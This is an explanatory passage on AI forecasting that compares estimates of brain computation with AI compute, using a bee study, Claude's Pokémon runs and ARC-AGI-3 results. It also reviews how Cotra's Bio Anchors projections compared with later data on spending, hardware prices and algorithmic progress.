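Shor's figure is 2 × 10^7, apparently because of a typing error (122 for 112).

For the bee, Shor used the synapse-counting formula with middle values from Carlsmith's ranges:

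- synapses: 10^9 × 0.3 firings per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s
- neurons: 10^6 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Shor counted only the mushroom bodies and took them to be a third of the brain, or 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. (If they have only 140,000 neurons, as some estimates assume, they are closer to a seventh.) About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, which allows 30 seconds per visit if they went in one at a time. Some of that time passed between visits, and Shor guessed that the decision itself took five seconds:

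4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP

That is 1,000 times the figure for the network.

### Recounting the network

Shor mentioned that calculating directly from the network's design would probably be more accurate, and Lee and colleagues give enough detail to do this. ResNet-12 has four blocks, each with three layers of 3 × 3 filters, and the picture's width and height halve after each block. At every position in the picture, a layer performs nine multiplications and additions for each pair of input and output channels.

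| Block | Picture size | Filters per layer | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 million |

The total is about 514 million multiply-adds. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan et al., 2024) gives 525 million for a ResNet-12 on pictures of the same size, a count that includes some small connections left out of the table. Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so the network needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. With this figure, the bee's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to about 20.

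Scaling by the number of layers gave a wrong estimate because ResNet-12's layers are wider. ResNet-12 even has more parameters than ResNet-18, according to *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022). ResNet-18 also shrinks a picture from 112 pixels across to 28 before most of its layers process it, so using small pictures reduces its computation less than Shor assumed.

But ResNet-12 is also much better at the task than the bees. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018), which introduced CIFAR-FS, includes a fairer match, a network with only four layers of 64 filters that scores 55.5%, almost exactly the bees' adjusted score. Counted the same way, this network needs about 14 million multiply-adds, or 2.8 × 10^7 FLOP. The ratio is then about 700, which is close to Shor's original figure because two errors in that figure nearly cancel. Shor used a network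 that was too good for the comparison and underestimated the compute it needs.

### What else the bee was doing

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the study in his newsletter, thought the comparison favoured the network because a program built for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. He said that bees also use their eyes to judge depth and detect movement, that they can probably classify a wider range of pictures than the network can, and that a bee might know the right answer but fly somewhere else. He guessed that accounting for these points would reduce the ratio by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20.

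The table shows how much such objections could matter. It starts from the four-layer network and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Bee's computation relative to the network's |
|---|---|
| Four-layer network, Shor's figures for the bee | 700 |
| The network has to process all five pictures the bee sees | 140 |
| The bee decides in one second | 140 |
| The bee takes the full 30 seconds | 4,000 |
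| A tenth of the mushroom bodies do the work | 70 |
| 0.3% of the mushroom bodies do the work | 2 |
| The bee could really score about 73%, so ResNet-12 is the match | 20 |
| Developers make the network ten times more efficient | 7,000 |

The second row corrects for the different number of pictures the network and the bee process per decision. Shor counted one picture per decision for the network, because it had already processed its examples. A bee has to look at a sample and four choices on each visit, though it may remember some of them from earlier visits.

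Nobody timed the bees' decisions, but there is reason to expect them to be slow. An insect's compound eye has poor resolution, and *Illusional Perspective across Humans and Bees*, a review of how both species see, describes bees compensating by scanning a complicated picture piece by piece, which takes longer for more complicated pictures. But bees spend much of a visit flying, and it's debatable whether that time should count as computation on the picture.

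The share of the brain used for classifying images matters even more. The range of 0.3% to 10% is Carlsmith's guess for the human visual cortex, and Shor suggested that it could also apply to the mushroom bodies. At the low end, the bee is almost as efficient as the network. Some evidence supports a small share. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence* describes two simple models based on recordings from bee neurons and not tuned to any visual task. The researchers found that simple feature detectors can account for some of the ways bees generalise from one pattern to another.

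Zhang and colleagues' full results for two individual bees give some evidence on motivation. In the category test with entirely new pictures, one bee chose correctly 76% of the time and the other 85%, well above the group's average. Two bees are too few to establish what the species can do, and the researchers may have picked good ones. But if a typical bee could score 73% when it tried, ResNet-12 would be the right match after all. These networks need about 37 times as much computation to score 73% as to score 55%, so a modest error in the bees' score changes the ratio a lot.

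### Whether the tasks are equally hard

A bee and a network can get the same score in very different ways. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees that seemed to have learned the concepts "above" and "below" in a task where they had to choose between two patterns by whether one shape was above or below another. The videos showed that the bees flew up to the patterns in a fixed way and inspected the parts in order, which turned the problem into telling simple shapes apart.

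The bees in the maze may also have relied on simple cues. All the landscapes had blue sky above a horizon, and the round flowers were all roughly symmetrical. Zhang and colleagues thought the bees probably combined several such cues, and didn't claim that a bee has a concept of a landscape. CIFAR-FS has far more varied pictures, from airplanes to cats. If the bees' task was easier, a network even smaller than the four-layer one could match them, which would raise the ratio. But processing a few simple cues would also use less of the bee's brain, which would lower the ratio.

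The effect of built-in knowledge is also hard to assess. Evolution may have prepared bees to recognise flowers and plants. If so, they would do worse on pictures as unfamiliar to them as the CIFAR-FS test categories were to the network. Shor doubted that this mattered much, because the pictures showed the plants from unusual angles and the bees were no better with flowers than with landscapes.

### The cost of learning

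One commenter on LessWrong objected that most of a network's computation goes into training, and expected that including it would bring the network closer to the bee. Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Their version that scored 72.8% trained for 21 rounds of 1,000 tasks, with 55 pictures per task, or about 1.2 million views of 48,000 different pictures. Assuming each view took three times as much computation as running the network on a picture, training took about 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

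At Shor's 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, a bee's brain performs 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP in the roughly ten days it takes to mature, only three or four times as much as the network's training. The commenter was therefore right, at least for this network. After those ten days, the bee can fly, navigate and find food, while the network can only classify small pictures. The calculation leaves out the bee's evolution and the network developers' earlier experiments.

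James Marshall of Opteran told Fortune (2022) that bees also learn from orders of magnitude fewer examples than a typical neural network. In the maze, the bees had trained on four pictures.

A second commenter said that developers could also cut the computation at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, for example by using 8-bit numbers or skipping parameters close to zero. Using 8-bit numbers makes each operation simpler but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Wibowo and colleagues achieved a smaller reduction with a different design. On a related test with the same collection of pictures, their network, with 149 million multiply-adds, averaged 66.5%, compared with 68.6% for a ResNet-12 with 525 million. Better training methods also help. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022), networks of the ResNet-12 type had reached 75.5% on the test that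 Shor used.

### From a bee to a person

Based on the bee result, Shor divided Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, by 1,000. This gave 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a transformative AI, compared with Cotra's central estimate of 10^16, which included a tenfold upward adjustment.

The range is wider than it needs to be. Shor used the same assumptions about synapses and neurons for the bee and the human. If synapses and neurons both take ten times more computation than Shor assumed, the estimates for both brains rise tenfold, but so does the ratio between the bee and the network, and the result for human-level AI stays the same. What remains is a calculation with no brain estimate in it:

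human-level FLOP/s = network's FLOP per decision ÷ seconds ÷ share of the bee's brain × size of a human brain in bees

A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a bee. With the four-layer network, five seconds and a third of the brain, the formula gives:

2.8 × 10^7 ÷ 5 ÷ (1/3) × 100,000 = 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Scaling by synapses instead of neurons could make this estimate ten times higher. Replacing the smaller network with ResNet-12 gives 6 × 10^13, even when scaling by neurons. The timing, the share of the brain and the choice of network are still uncertain, and the estimate still assumes that a human mind is like a hundred thousand bee-sized image classifiers.

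When Shor put the lower range into Cotra's forecasting model and left everything else unchanged, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move only as far as 2045 because the comparison was so uncertain. Shah also arrived at about 2045, by using his ratio of 20 instead of 1,000. Applying Shah's factor of 50 to the recounted ResNet-12 ratio, which is already about 20, would make the bee appear more efficient than the network. But it would also count the argument about motivation twice, because choosing ResNet-12 already assumes that the bees could have done better than they did.

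Shor also saw the result as mild support for Cotra's whole approach. If brains and networks had differed by a factor of a billion, brain comparisons would be useless for forecasting, but a factor of 1,000 is not much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's brain estimate. This standard is lenient, because Carlsmith's ranges put the bee's five seconds of computation anywhere from 3 × 10^8 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP, and almost any plausible network would have met it. Although the factor of 1,000 counted as agreement, it was still large enough to move the forecast by fifteen years.

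### People in place of bees

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a later comparison on LessWrong, uses human vision. It notes that programs now label pictures about as well as people do, and compares one of them, CoAtNet-7, with the primary visual cortex. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture, or 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The primary visual cortex has about 1% of the brain's volume and 0.3% of its neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 3 × 10^15 to 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

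This is close to Carlsmith's 10^15, but the program and the brain region are a poor match. The primary visual cortex mostly detects simple features such as edges, and people need later areas to recognise what they are looking at. Including those areas would increase the matching share of the brain and lower the estimate.

The choice of classifier matters more. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2, which Carlsmith used in his version of this calculation. That ratio exceeds the larger of his two allowances for the gap between EfficientNet-B2 and human vision, which is a factor of 1,000.

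## Language models playing Pokémon beside a ten-year-old

In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI not specially trained for the task would play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In August, she judged in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that this had already happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and the newer Claude Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake, in June after about 50 hours of play.

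She thought a ten-year-old would need roughly as long. But a child's brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate, while she estimated that Claude used perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. She concluded that Claude seemed to learn the game with significantly less computation than a child would.

Cotra is interested in games because they show how much a program can learn by trial and error over several hours of play. Epoch AI tests models on games for a similar reason, since working out an unfamiliar game resembles learning a new job. Cotra thinks the fairest way to compare a person with a program for this purpose is by the compute each uses to reach the same level. Comparing hours is less fair because a company can make the same model faster or slower by changing the hardware.

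### Counting the tokens

Cotra didn't work out the totals, but her figures give a break-even point:

50 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

1.8 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 450 million tokens

The model comes out ahead if it finished the game on fewer than 450 million tokens, or 2,500 a second for 50 hours.

Anthropic published no token count, step count or cost for the FireRed run. The best substitute is a partial replication from July 2026 by the blogger qingze, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed for 2,000 turns, with one screenshot and one decision per turn. It won the first of the game's eight badges in a run that took 6 hours 45 minutes and cost $73.50. A typical turn added 1,071 tokens of new input, and the model wrote 257 tokens per turn on average. It also drew on about 18,700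 tokens of earlier history, which the provider didn't have to process again because it had stored the results. New input and output together came to about 2.7 million tokens for the run, or 110 a second, less than a twentieth of the break-even rate.

Two ways of scaling this up to the whole game give totals that differ by a factor of eight. By qingze's estimate, the run covered about 10% of the main story, which implies 20,000 turns in all. But the game's clock advanced only 19 minutes, and a human playthrough takes about 25 hours, which implies nearly 160,000 turns.

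| Basis for scaling up the 2,000 turns | Tokens | FLOP | Relative to the child's 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the story | 27 million | 1.1 × 10^19 | 0.06 |
| 10% of the story, if the model reprocessed its history every turn | 400 million | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.9 |
| 19 minutes of a 25-hour game | 210 million | 8 × 10^19 | 0.5 |

The model uses less compute than the child in every row, although the two amounts are nearly equal in the last row if the child also finishes in 25 hours.

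Cotra's two inputs matter more than the token count. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token corresponds to a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Anthropic doesn't disclose the real number. A LessWrong comment, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, links Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, to a design with 10 trillion parameters. If Fable were that large and used every parameter for each token, the break-even point would fall to 9 million tokens, and even the lowest estimate in the table would be three times that. This is an extreme case, because large models usually use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain puts the break-even point anywhere from 4.5 million to 45 billion tokens.

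Opus 4.7's run is harder to assess. Cotra says it took about 112,000 steps over several months, which would put break-even at 4,000 tokens per step. But *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a LessWrong post by people who followed the runs, reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, spent 112,000 steps in a single dungeon. Cotra's figure may therefore be for Opus 4.5, not Opus 4.7.

### Guides in the training data

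The comparison counts only the compute used during play. It leaves out the child's first ten years, which add 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, and the model's training, which took around 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026, some 3,000 times as much. It also leaves out evolution's contribution to the child's brain. These omissions make sense if the aim is to compare how quickly each player learns something new, but then the game has to be new to both.

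Fable already knew about FireRed from its training, and instructions not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon couldn't remove what it had learned. In the model's reasoning, qingze found a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" that appeared 141 turns before the game first mentioned the item. Fable later recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze ran a second test of the same model on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that has almost no guides. In 2,000 turns, the model made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. It also wrote 80% more tokens, and the run cost $113.44. The model walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and couldn't find it again five hours later when it needed to go there for a quest.

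These runs allow a rough correction to Cotra's result. For the stretch of FireRed that Fable played, a person's brain would use about nine times as much compute as the model did. For the unfamiliar, fan-made game, assuming the same amount of new input per turn, the brain would use only two or three times as much. By this estimate, most of the model's advantage in FireRed came from familiarity with the game. The correction is rough because, as qingze points out, the fan-made game also starts with a much harder maze.

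Tools around the model can help too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had stronger software around it, finished *Pokémon Blue* a year before Claude finished *Red*. For Opus 4.7, the developer added tools to zoom in on the screen and save screenshots, and let the model send more button presses per step. Nobody has run the older models with these additions, so their effect is unknown. Better vision was probably more important. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept overlooking a key card on the floor, and Opus 4.6 got stuck near the end because it didn't recognise the floor switches in a puzzle. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. Tools are less of a concern for Fable's run, which Anthropic says used only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

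### Games with fewer guides

Cotra's harder prediction was about *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in March 2026 in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. She gave a 20% chance that an AI would win as often as a top player with 50 hours' experience, given similar time to practise and no guides in its training data. In August she judged that this hadn't happened. *AgenticSTS* (2026) tested agents that had software designed for the game, and they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. She granted that they probably hadn't practised for the equivalent of 50 hours, but doubted that more practice would have brought them to the top human level.

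Models have since improved a lot. By October, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) found them winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. For the sequel alone, *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports that the best language models won 35% of runs at the highest difficulty. Human players of all levels won 11% to 20% of the runs they uploaded, on slightly later versions of the game. The best models therefore seem to do better than the typical uploader, but they remain well below AlphaDefect itself, a program trained only for this game, which wins 62% to 77% of runs depending on the character.

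AlphaDefect also shows a weakness in using equal compute as the standard. Its most heavily trained network learned for 10.9 days, mostly on one consumer graphics card rated at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At full speed, the card would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, less than half of what a brain performs in 50 hours by Cotra's figure. This excludes failed experiments and the processors that ran the game. But the network made 6.7 billion decisions in training, as many as in eight million full games, while a person might play a few dozen games in 50 hours. As with AlphaGo Zero, total compute doesn't reflect this difference in experience. Cotra's condition that the AI have no special training for the game rules out this kind of learning.

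Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning during play more directly. A model plays an obscure board game ten times, taking notes, and its final score is the better of its scores in the last two games. In the first experiments, practice made almost no difference. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives when given ten games than when given two. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models also improved substantially over ten games. These models are newer than the Claude that finished FireRed, so that Claude may have relied more on memory and less on learning than a model repeating the run today would.

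### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark further limits the role of prior knowledge by using small puzzle games that its makers invented for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so random trial and error scores poorly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the earliest results in the table. The middle two come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the last two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

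| Model | Setup | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | $25,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | $20,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red but scored almost nothing here. That fits the idea that it relied heavily on memorized guides in Pokémon, but the setup may also have lowered its score. The standard software discards a model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarizing old history instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%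 and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra is well above that with either setup. In a run that kept its reasoning, it finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed. These games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the result may not carry over to messier tasks.

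Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less compute. ARC Prize gives only Astra's total cost for the test, which was $18,817. It paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted. For Astra to cost as little per game, the test would have to include nearly 1,500 games, while the public demonstration set has 25.

A rough version of Cotra's calculation is possible here too. The testers spent about ten minutes on each game, in which a human brain would use 6 × 10^17 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. According to Simon Willison's blog, Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens. If output made up half the bill, Astra generated about 190 million tokens. At Cotra's 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP, as much as human brains would use on 125 games. Unless the test has more than 125 games, Astra used more compute per game than people did, the opposite of Cotra's result for Pokémon.

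## A forecast built on brain comparisons, and how it fared

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used brain comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. It then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Many forecasters now expect transformative AI about twenty years sooner. Nobody can check her brain figures until such an AI exists, but her projections about the industry can be compared with six years of data. Most of the error in those projections comes from her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve.

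### From a running brain to a training run

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. In a 2022 summary of her report, Epoch AI splits this into how much training compute the model would need with 2020 methods and when that much compute would become affordable.

Her main method starts from the size of the finished model. She put it at 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", ten times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, because people read about that many per second.

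Training compute is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples depends on the number of parameters. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique by one of the earliest writers on AI risk, puts the model at 3 × 10^14 parameters and its training at 10^13 rounds. The length of each example is called the horizon, which is the time a learner waits for feedback. The horizon may be just the length of a sentence if the task is to judge whether that sentence is true, but it could be years if the task is to run a company.

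Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds:

10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP

Epoch AI gives a median ten times higher for this range, probably because Cotra adjusted her first figures in light of existing AI systems. She also made three estimates using other methods and weighted each one.

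| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 15% | 10^32 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1,000 to 10^6 seconds | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 20% | 10^37 |
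| Evolution since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| All of these are much too low | 10% | |

The lifetime estimate is like Carey's childhood milestone, but it runs to age 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 32 years of computation comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought such low figures implausible because people's designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because, if the figures were correct, a program with AlphaStar's compute would have had a good chance of being transformative. She therefore set her median 10,000 times higher. She was right to raise it, since PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and did not transform the world.

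To estimate the computation used by evolution, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each had the computing power of a nematode worm. In the genome estimate, the model has a brain's processing power but far fewer parameters, so it needs fewer examples. Each example lasts for years, though, because evolution selects genomes by how they perform over a whole life.

### From a training run to a date

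To find out when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra projected three trends:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold
- spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy
- algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years.

Multiplying these trends gives the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better methods. With Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32).

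Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Others expected transformative AI later. When superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, supplied their own inputs in 2022, the model gave only a 35% chance by 2070.

### How the inputs compare with the data

Two reviews have compared the projections with Epoch AI's measurements. John Crox published the first in February 2025, examining a related model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Davidson had added a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up further progress. A year later, Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which covers both models.

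Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. Neither accounted for longer training runs, which added some growth. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3-fold a year when it was about 3-fold. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

If better methods supplied a factor of 1.3 in the expected 3.6-fold annual growth, physical compute should have grown about 2.8-fold a year. It actually grew 3.6-fold, which equals the expected total only by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual total growth. Crox reports a wider gap, about 12-fold actual growth against 2.5-fold expected, because he compares with the slower growth in the default settings of Davidson's model.

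A simplified version of Cotra's calculation, which ignores her upper limits on each trend, shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and her medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 10^11. The first three rows of the table assume that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year afterwards, as she expected.

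| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in physical compute | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, Cotra's input | As Cotra expected | 2046 |
| 1.7-fold, the rate in her main source | As Cotra expected | 2040 |
| 3-fold, as measured | As Cotra expected | 2034 |
| 3-fold, as measured | 3.6-fold, as measured | 2031 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by twelve years. Changing the horizon shifts it by about as much. With Cotra's growth rates, her short-horizon median gives 2040 and her long-horizon median gives 2052, although the latter requires 100,000 times as much compute. The choice of brain comparison affects the date less when compute grows faster. At the measured growth rate, the two medians give 2028 and 2033.

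The last row assumes that growth continues at its recent pace, which would soon become very expensive. So far there is little sign of the slowdown in spending that Cotra expected after 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year. Her assumption was about the largest single training run, though, and these totals also include the cost of serving customers and running experiments.

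### Why algorithmic progress was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

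She then slowed this to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been optimizing directly for the image test, which they can't do for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment explains part of the error, but even the unadjusted rate is only 1.7-fold a year.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. OpenAI's summary of the study included faster examples from newer fields, such as the 61-fold saving in translation over three years, or almost fourfold a year. Cotra could have taken these as a warning that progress at the frontier might be faster, though they were isolated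 cases.

### A figure in FLOP needs a date

An estimate of the hardware needed for human-level AI goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose training some system would have taken 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods. The table shows how much computation the training would take six years later, and how long it would run on Colossus 2 at a third of its peak speed.

| Fall in the requirement per year | FLOP needed in 2026 | Time on Colossus 2 |
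|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 23 days |
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10^26 | 5 days |
| 1.6-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 33 hours |
| 3-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 | 46 minutes |

After six years, the estimates that use 1.3-fold and 3-fold yearly rates differ by a factor of 150. For comparison, Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. AI systems change while the brain doesn't, so the conversion factor between them goes out of date. Cotra's factor of ten compares brains with the AI systems of 2020, and Shor's much lower factor, based on bees, also depends on which image classifier she used.

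The same correction applies when comparing a new model with an old estimate. GPT-6 Astra took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train. With 2020 methods, it would have taken 4 × 10^27 FLOP at Cotra's rate of progress, or 7 × 10^29 at the measured rate. The first figure is below her lifetime median of 10^28. If the second is right, Astra passed that median by a factor of 66 without having an effect like the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence that even her raised lifetime estimate was too low.

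The threefold rate is uncertain, partly because researchers measure different things. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year.

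MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers could match a given level of capability between 2023 and 2025. Its estimate, which includes training after pretraining, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought this too high, but thought threefold too low, because an estimate based on pretraining leaves out later training and the benefit of learning from stronger models' outputs. Catching up is easier than leading, so a rate for matching existing models may not apply to a capability nobody has reached.

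Some of the savings also depend on having a lot of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale. So if growth in compute slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

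### How Davidson's model reaches 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's calculation is less favourable to the brain comparisons behind the model. Updating the growth rates only moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034, and Crox also had to lower the compute requirement to get 2030.

He did this by estimating how much AI could already do. He put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and judged that they could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, with much of the increase coming near the end. Open Philanthropy puts the gap between 20% and 100% at 10,000-fold. Starting from 2.5%, Crox got 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, 5,000 times less than the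 model's original 10^36.

The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as budgets ran out and for a range of other assumptions, which gave an average of 2030. About half of the change therefore comes from replacing a figure based on the brain with one based on what AI systems can do. The new figure is uncertain too, because Crox found the 2.5% hard to support with data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened.

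### The critics and the record

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He pointed out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and machines use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative, and he thought the same was true of computation. He argued that the date depends on three things: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first, but they can predict that the hardware requirement will fall, so a brain-based figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

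He also pointed to earlier forecasts, saying that Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010. He cited a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and observed that Cotra's forecast of 2050 fitted it exactly.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's dialogue said he had misread Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted a passage from Moravec's 1988 book, which predicted that supercomputers costing $10 million would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and that machines costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. Kokotajlo read the book as forecasting that machines would surpass people within fifty years, or by 2038. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still gives 2010 as Moravec's original date for human-level AI. Platt's rule fits Cotra's forecast and also Kurzweil's, since he named 2029 in about 1999.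 It doesn't fit the current range, which Alexander puts at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered the main objection by saying that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods, without claiming that they would build it that way. Her date is a soft upper bound, because a better method could only bring it forward. This is a fair account of her reasoning, but readers mostly remembered the median. Cotra also thought the model overstated the chance of an early date, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

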